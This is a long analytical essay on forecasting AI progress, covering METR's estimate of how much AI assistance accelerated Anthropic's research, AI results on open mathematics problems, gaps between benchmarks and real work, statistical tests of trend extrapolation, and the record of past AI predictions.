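METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, with AECI scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is based on an unusually close inspection, for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw training data, internal surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff.

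Estimates had been rising as new models arrived. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the documentation for a newer Haiku model put it at about 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included the latest internal models. The estimate depends on a few recent data points, which is a reason for caution, but so far each new one has raised it.

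METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Without that help, Anthropic would still have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, if the contributions simply add up. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

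In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model gave a far higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for a company. METR's own productivity trials had already shown that programmers can badly misjudge how much time they save.

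Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons METR thought the 1.9 figure might be misleading. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in overall ability. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal rate look like an acceleration.

Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier without speeding up the frontier itself. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments,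 but it means AI assistance can explain less of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and which conclusions they affected. It also said much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

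That is a fair reason for secrecy, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics already doubted METR's ability to act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's conclusion was inconvenient for Anthropic, however. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of the company's progress. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it reached that threshold.

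The 1.9 figure is good evidence that one leading company improved faster on checkable tasks over the past year. The 80% figure is much weaker evidence because its basis is mostly hidden. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the visit and had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Open problems in mathematics

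Mathematics is the clearest case of an abrupt change in what AI produces. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

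*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, reports that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most in mathematicians' papers had been resolved in the previous six months. More were resolved in those six months than from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

Applying AI Impacts' formula to these counts gives a jump of at least 33 years, because half a year brought more progress than the previous 34 years. Even at the record rate of four a year, 32 solutions would have taken eight years. The first figure is well above the ten-year threshold, which neither chess nor image recognition reached. The measure is also close to what mathematicians care about, and AI Impacts found large jumps to be rarer in such measures.

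The result doesn't require a jump in the underlying ability. Many good mathematicians have tried and failed to solve the famous open problems. If a lot of these problems are only slightly too hard for people, AI systems that pass the human level could solve many of them at about the same time, as can happen on a benchmark with a high α. Companies can also run a model on thousands of problems at once, whereas few mathematicians spend years on more than a handful.

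djbinder found no evidence that AI was mostly finding counterexamples, even though a single one can refute a conjecture and is often easy to check. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

The pace can't last on this measure, because at most 68 of the 100 problems remain and they may be the harder ones. Computers can also check results more reliably in mathematics than in any other subject. The proofs therefore show how abrupt progress can be under the best conditions for AI, but they are weaker evidence about work that is harder to check.

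### Benchmarks and real work

Jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that experts may disagree about. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate is substantially lower when people assess the whole result than when a program scores it. So it matters whether measures of real work show the same growth as benchmarks.

Revenue is the broadest of these measures. According to Todd, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The combined growth rate could rise like this without any company speeding up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold, their total grows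 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The total speeds up because the faster-growing company makes up more of it each year.

METR found much less impressive results when it tested AI models on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% reduction. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two achieved reductions of about 1% and 1.5%, and two others made no real progress. The test was demanding because the models started from a program that experts had been improving for almost two years. It also predates the models of autumn 2026.

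Naam makes the strongest case that benchmarks exaggerate AI capability, using figures from inside AI companies. The longest real research tasks that agents completed 80% of the time would take a person about nine minutes at Google, and 16 minutes at OpenAI after Naam adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google (about six hours) and 33 times as long for OpenAI (about nine hours). Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the task length at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

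Definitions explain part of the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Reading a nine-hour benchmark horizon as nine hours of an AI researcher's work would therefore greatly overstate present abilities.

Whether agents are also improving more slowly at real work depends on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives the following rough horizons.

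| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6× |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on benchmarks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Two ranges are too few for a precise fit, and the 80% figures fall outside both. Even so, the results are consistent with Naam's claim that reliability on short tasks improved slowly. They also show that agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks. Employers who can easily check an agent's work will benefit from that improvement much sooner than those who need the work to be right nearly every time.

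OpenAI's figures also vary by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The average success rate can therefore rise either because agents improve or because researchers give them more of the work they already do well.

Progress has been fast on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

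On the curve behind the Epoch index, going from 2.5% to 21% requires 2.4 times the gain in ability that going from 21% to 41% does, although each step adds about 20 points. Most of the improvement in ability had therefore come by the time agents could do a fifth of the projects, even though the last step looks the most sudden. Fable 5.2 still fell short of a professional on more than half of the projects.

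## Statistical tests of extending a trend

A forecaster could extend any of the trends measured up to November 2026 to 2027 or 2030. Researchers can judge how much to trust such a forecast by testing the method on older technologies, whose later history is known. In hindcasting, a researcher picks a past year, uses a fixed rule and only the data up to that year to forecast the following years, and compares the forecasts with what happened.

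### Six formulas and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for extending past trends, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. It measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit.

| Formula | What the cost depends on | Forecasting record |
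|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Total production to date | Best overall |
| Wright's law, lagged | Total production up to a year earlier | Similar to Wright's law |
| Moore's law, generalised | Time | Nearly as good, slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse a short way ahead |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and current production | Worse far ahead |
| Nordhaus | Time and total production | Large, erratic errors |

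The last formula fitted past costs well but forecast badly, as formulas flexible enough to fit noise typically do. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a formula will forecast well.

Moore's and Wright's laws imply different causes of falling costs. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, whatever anyone does. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. But production of most technologies grew roughly exponentially, which makes the two laws almost indistinguishable. If cost falls by 10% a year and total production doubles every two years, then cost also falls by 19% per doubling of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

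The laws would give different forecasts if production growth changed. The same problem affects AI, where time, spending and training compute have all risen together. A trend line plotted over time can't show what would happen if spending stopped growing.

Nagy and colleagues found that exponential improvement was common and that computing stood out mainly for how fast it improved. They contrast this with Bill Gates's claim that exponential improvement is rare and that information technology has spoiled people. The choice of technology affected the size of the forecast errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

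### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of the simplest forecasting rule should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so if one leaves the cost 10% above its trend, the best forecast continues from the new level instead of returning to the old line. Forecasts made this way were more accurate than those from a line fitted through all the points, especially for the next few years.

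The rule itself is to start from the latest cost and extend the average yearly change. Its expected squared error, on a logarithmic scale, is

error variance = *K*² × (*t* + *t*² ÷ *m*)

where *K*² is the variance of the yearly shocks, *t* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term is there because *t* new shocks accumulate before the forecast date. The second is there because the estimated trend is itself slightly wrong. Its variance is *K*² ÷ *m*, and extending it for *t* years multiplies the mistake by *t*, and so the variance by *t*².

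The table gives the multiplier in brackets for three lengths of record. The last column gives the square root of the multiplier for *m* = 6, which is the typical error measured in yearly shocks.

| Years ahead | *m* = 2 | *m* = 6 | *m* = 30 | Typical error, *m* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

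The two terms are equal when *t* equals *m*. When *t* is larger, the error in the estimated trend contributes more than all the new shocks together. A forecaster with six years of data therefore has good reason to be wary of forecasting more than six years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They estimated each trend from only five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead from every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, mainly because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another like it. Once the model allowed for this, it matched the errors well. Trends did change, but not by enough or often enough to make forecasting useless.

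Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, the most that the main test covered. This is evidence against discarding old data whenever recent progress looks different. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

The test's error estimates apply to technologies that kept improving, which is a weakness for AI because whether it will keep improving is part of what people want to forecast. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole records, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting in the 1970s could not have known which technologies to drop.

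### Why short AI series support only short forecasts

METR's time-horizon data start with a model from 2019, so *m* = 6 is about right for a forecast made in 2025 and slightly low for one made now. The formula also needs a value for *K*, the size of the yearly shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. On their fitted line, a typical shock in a fast-moving technology is roughly three quarters the size of a year's progress.

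If AI progress were equally noisy, a five-year forecast based on six yearly changes would typically miss by 3.0 × 0.76, or about 2.3 years of progress. For a time horizon that doubles every seven months, that error is a factor of about 15 in either direction. A one-year forecast would typically miss by a factor of between two and three. Doubling the squared errors, to match the real data, would raise the typical five-year error to a factor of nearly 50.

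These figures come from the costs of other technologies, and AI capability may be less noisy. If its shocks were half as large, the typical five-year error would still be a factor of about four, before any correction for runs of good and bad years. Forecasters can't yet resolve this by testing old forecasts of advanced AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge how well calibrated its methods are.

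A trend measured only since 2024 (*m* = 2) is even less reliable, because its error variance five years ahead is nearly twice as large as with *m* = 6. The forecaster must also estimate the size of the shocks from the same few changes. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured relative to that estimate, by (*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3), which is 1.7 for six changes and has no finite value for three.

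METR tests several models a year, which helps to estimate the size of the shocks but does much less to estimate the trend. In a random walk, the average yearly change depends only on the first and last readings and the time between them, so twenty readings over two years give the same average as the first and last alone. If the scatter came only from errors in measuring each model, extra readings would help more in estimating the trend.

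### Trend models against experts

Experts might forecast better than a formula because they know about new designs and planned factories that don't appear in past data. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They checked forecasts of 2019 costs from experts and from four simple models, based on either Moore's or Wright's law, against the actual costs.

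The models did better than the experts overall. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' middle forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges were much more likely to include it. The experts' ranges were often too narrow, a common problem that Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) describe in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*.

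Although formulas beat the experts, both methods were too pessimistic. In five of the six technologies, costs fell further than the middle forecasts implied. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither method fully predicted.

The evidence is limited because the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, and the six technologies shared many of the same causes. If one set of policies made them all cheaper, they provide fewer than six independent tests. The researchers themselves warned against concluding that models usually beat experts. Their result does support using a simple trend as the starting point and asking anyone who departs from it to explain why. (Forecasts that people have made about AI have their own record, which the next section covers.)

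### Why an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential

The error formula assumes that the average growth rate stays the same. A forecaster who chooses the wrong kind of curve can make much larger errors. For example, *The structure of technological learning* found that different reasonable models gave materially different costs for the equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, even when they all assumed the same fall in cost per doubling of production.

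Early readings from an S-curve look even more like an exponential when the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from them. Suppose AI time horizons follow an S-curve, doubling every six months at first, reaching 16 hours at the midpoint and levelling off at 32 hours. A forecaster who doesn't know this takes five readings, the last of them six months before the midpoint, and fits an exponential to them.

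| Months from midpoint | True S-curve (hours) | Fitted exponential (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| −24 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| −18 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| −12 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| −6 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| 0 | 16 | 21 |
| 6 | 21 | 38 |
| 12 | 26 | 69 |
| 18 | 28 | 125 |

The exponential fits all five readings to within 6%, but with a doubling time of 6.9 months instead of six, so the early slowdown looks like slightly slower growth. A year after the midpoint, its forecast is 2.7 times too high.

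Real measurements are much less precise than this. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12. With errors that large, a single reading could not reliably separate the two curves even 18 months after the midpoint. Several readings would separate them better, but a plateau could still begin well before anyone could confirm it.

### The case for a levelling-off

In a February 2026 paper, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's time horizons fitted a slowdown as well as continued exponential growth. They used METR's data on the 15 models that had been state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and put its midpoint far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

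Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the two fits measure error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives early and recent models equal weight. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself. On that scale, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, which counts for more than the 12-minute error of predicting 16 minutes when the true horizon is four. The S-curve therefore depends mostly on the last few models and little on the six years of doublings before them.

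Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from pretraining and the ordinary training after it. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Each ability follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. On this account, base ability levelled off because larger training runs became too expensive, and reasoning ability then kept the total rising.

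The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their average squared error on the time horizons.

| Curve | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two parts, each an S-curve | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
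| Two parts, each a flexible curve | 512 |
| Two parts, each an exponential | 2,875 |

These scores are poor evidence about which shape is right. The two-part exponential becomes an ordinary exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could hardly have done worse than METR's curve if both had been fitted to minimise this error. Its error is more than eight times as large because the curves were fitted to different targets, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it, the same procedure that made Nordhaus's formula look good.

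The two-part model also assumes the levelling-off. Any product of S-curves must reach a ceiling, so the data can affect only how high the ceiling is and when it is reached. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast. They think the main question is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive, which curve fitting can't answer.

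### Checking the projection against later results

The single S-curve soon conflicted with a new measurement. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint in June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released shortly before then, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, which implies a ceiling of a little under four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with the lower end of its interval above five hours. METR had changed its test in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to a little under six hours, about half the estimate for Opus 4.6.

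The two-part model is harder to test because it allows more growth. By June 2026 both abilities had reached at least half of their ceilings, so each could contribute less than another doubling, and the model allows less than a fourfold rise in the time horizon after that date unless a new technology arrives. A fourfold rise would take until August 2027 at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, but only until December 2026 or January 2027 at the pace since 2024.

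The faster trend should therefore be reaching the model's limit about now, but METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Other evidence up to November shows no levelling-off. METR found that month that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at least as fast as its earlier trend.

The starting level was probably too low as well. Extending a seven-month doubling time from o3 gives about eight hours in early July 2026, when the two forecasts were still close together. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 had already passed eight hours in February. METR's long-run exponential and the two-part model both seem to have underestimated progress, though the wide interval for Opus 4.6 leaves some doubt.

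These results count against the dates that Ge and colleagues gave, but they can't rule out a later plateau. A new S-curve fitted to the 2026 data would have a later midpoint, and anyone who prefers the two-part model could add a third part for whatever has sustained progress since. Because both models can be adjusted this way, the general idea of a plateau is hard to refute and of little use for predicting when growth will slow.

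### Straight lines and a possible bend

In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker, a METR researcher, defends extending the trend. He says most people distrust such lines at first, then make their own guesses about AI and find that the lines did better. He admits that this isn't much of an argument for someone who hasn't had the experience, and presents the essay more as an illustration than as evidence.

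He starts by assuming that AI's level differs greatly between kinds of work but that its rate of improvement is similar. METR's comparison of domains, which found similar trends at very different levels, gave him some support. On that assumption, writing quality and research judgement also double every three to seven months, though he doesn't take this literally. Neither has an agreed unit, so it is unclear what a doubling would mean.

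Becker is more sceptical about the apparent bend in METR's trend around 2024, which many people attribute to reinforcement learning. He offers three other explanations. AI companies may increasingly train their models on work that resembles METR's tasks, because training and the tasks both need answers that a computer can check easily. The harder tasks may favour AI in some way, for instance by letting it check its score without limit. Or the bend may be due to chance, because about 20 effective data points are too few to reliably tell a change of trend from noise.

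The random-walk model gives a rough idea of how large a speed-up chance could produce. Measured in doublings, time horizons on METR's original tasks grew about 80% faster after the start of 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. If the yearly shocks are again worth three quarters of a year's progress, growth averaged over two years would typically differ from its true rate by 54%. A rate at least 80% too fast would then occur by chance about 7% of the time, even if the forecaster knew the long-run rate exactly. The probability would be higher if good years tended to come in runs.

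Becker's caution was therefore reasonable for the data up to the end of 2025. If growth stayed 80% above trend for four years, the chance would fall to about 2%. With smaller shocks, fewer years of data would be enough to settle the question. The record for space launches is longer, and *From Sputnik to Starship* reports a statistical test suggesting that since 2010 launch costs have fallen faster as the total payload sent to orbit has grown.

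More data of the same kind would not settle whether Becker's first explanation is right. If companies train on work like METR's tasks, the bend is real on those tasks but would be shallower on a more representative set. For that case, Becker suggests a forecast in which pretraining improves most abilities together, perhaps doubling them every six months, and later training adds faster progress in the subjects a company chooses, such as software engineering. Over two years, doubling every six months gives a 16-fold gain, while METR's pace since 2024 on its original tasks gives about a 100-fold gain. A forecaster who applies the programming trend to work that companies have not targeted could therefore overestimate the gain by a factor of about six, even if neither rate changes.

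## The record of past AI forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They were not close to that by 1985. His forecast is the usual example of overconfidence about AI, but many forecasters since 2020 have underestimated its progress.

### Human-level AI, often about twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The dates often differed by fifty years. Thirty-four of the 95, the largest group, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered in much the same way, so the newer ones may have had no better basis.

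One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant without the risk of being proved wrong during their career. Another is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the second explanation, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

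Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and amateurs gave indistinguishable predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one option. Kurzweil, Brooks and three others appeared in both the expert and amateur groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

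| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but look quite different. People who work on AGI were the most optimistic. Their optimism is only weak evidence that AGI is near, because people who think it is near are more likely to choose that work. The clustering remained after the correction in every group except "others".

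### Forecasts that AI overtook

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The hardest benchmark for AI was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model scored 6.9% when the forecasts were commissioned.

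Two other forecasts concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the odds that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, had given in an exchange in November 2021. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records on questions of all kinds. The organisers published the first outcomes in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

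| Forecaster | Made in | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 2021 | Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind | 2021 | Best MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| Christiano | 2021 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% chance | Yes, July 2025 |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | at least 16% chance | Yes, July 2025 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Yes, July 2025 |
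| Tournament's experts | 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Yes, July 2025 |

The Hypermind forecasters predicted a best MATH score of 12.7% and did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Google published the record score, from its Minerva model, on the day the 12.7% forecast came due. A day earlier the best score was still about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high. When progress comes in a large step, a forecast for a fixed date can go from too optimistic to far too pessimistic overnight.

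Carelessness alone does not explain the forecasters' errors. Steinhardt had thought their MATH forecasts aggressive. He also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and the 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of what they expected for 2026. A reader suggested, admittedly in hindsight, that looking at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks could have helped. On a language test called Lambada, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, which would have justified a much wider forecast range.

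Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, which tested whether image-recognition systems could cope with pictures altered to fool them.

Forecasters did better the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the new MATH record of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. He had estimated the gains from particular changes, such as larger models and better prompting, and thought a 14-point gain on MATH was easy to imagine. The actual gain was about 18 points. The forecasting site Metaculus did about as well by combining its users' predictions, but Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were far too low for the second time.

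In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI reached on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Better language models drove these three results and the Olympiad gold, so the four were not independent. If they had been, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

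### Whether the Olympiad bet tested gradual against abrupt progress

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky about how AI will transform the world. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that anyone who can build something impressive could have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that people would already have found that version useful. Yudkowsky expects a threshold. He argues that the Wright brothers built the first aircraft that could fly at all, rather than improving on one that almost worked. Likewise, he says, human brains have only about four times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, yet humans went on to build nuclear reactors.

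Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities were still easy to make. AI companies work directly on whatever makes their products useful, so he expected them to miss fewer such gains. He still put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at about one in three.

The two views differ most about events that may be decades away, so Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would be settled sooner. The Olympiad was the best they found. Christiano thought he could predict the next few years well enough that a gold medal would surprise him, while Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict and considered such surprises more likely.

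Because Yudkowsky gave gold at least twice the probability that Christiano did, a gold medal favours his view by about two to one. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's about 67%. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been only 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his own probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also said the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people compete, because AI theorem-proving had almost no trend to extend and companies had invested little in it.

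Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. Christiano conceded, but a Google DeepMind system had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, and OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and missed the hardest. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025, and that forecast held up.

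The outcome therefore doesn't settle the argument, because the bet was about a date, and either fast, steady progress or a sudden jump can reach a milestone early. A silver medal one year and a gold the next, without solving the hardest problem, looks more like fast, steady progress than a jump. The result is better evidence that both men underestimated the pace, since even Yudkowsky's stated probability was well below 50%.

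### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the car. Walker's 2017 forecasts for cars and pilots also predicted faster change than occurred.

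Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, partly to counter such promises, and has scored them every New Year since. He has mostly been right that driverless cars would spread slowly. He also predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, but Waymo offered this in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks objects that people still help the cars remotely. He did better in predicting that the next big idea after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that idea.

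Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 people whose deadlines passed unmet, 22 of whom had expected progress too soon. The list can't show how often forecasters are too optimistic, because it includes only predictions with a deadline, such as "within ten years." Someone who wrongly says "not in my lifetime" may never appear on it.

Forecasters who score every prediction they make give a fairer picture of accuracy. The annual State of AI Report makes predictions for the next 12 months and scores its own record at 44% on hardware and 38% on investment. Its wrong predictions more often missed the timing than the direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. This happened, but only after the 12 months had passed.

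Hinton and Musk were forecasting the automation of whole jobs in hospitals and on public roads, where errors can kill and regulators are involved. MATH and the Olympiad are tests with clear answers, and a model can take them without anyone's permission. The tournament's results fit this difference. Its participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated it in green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

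The pattern has exceptions, since the effects of AI can also exceed forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Many of these forecasters expected AI to automate AI research soon, so they may have been more inclined than most people to predict fast progress.

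### How surveys of researchers moved

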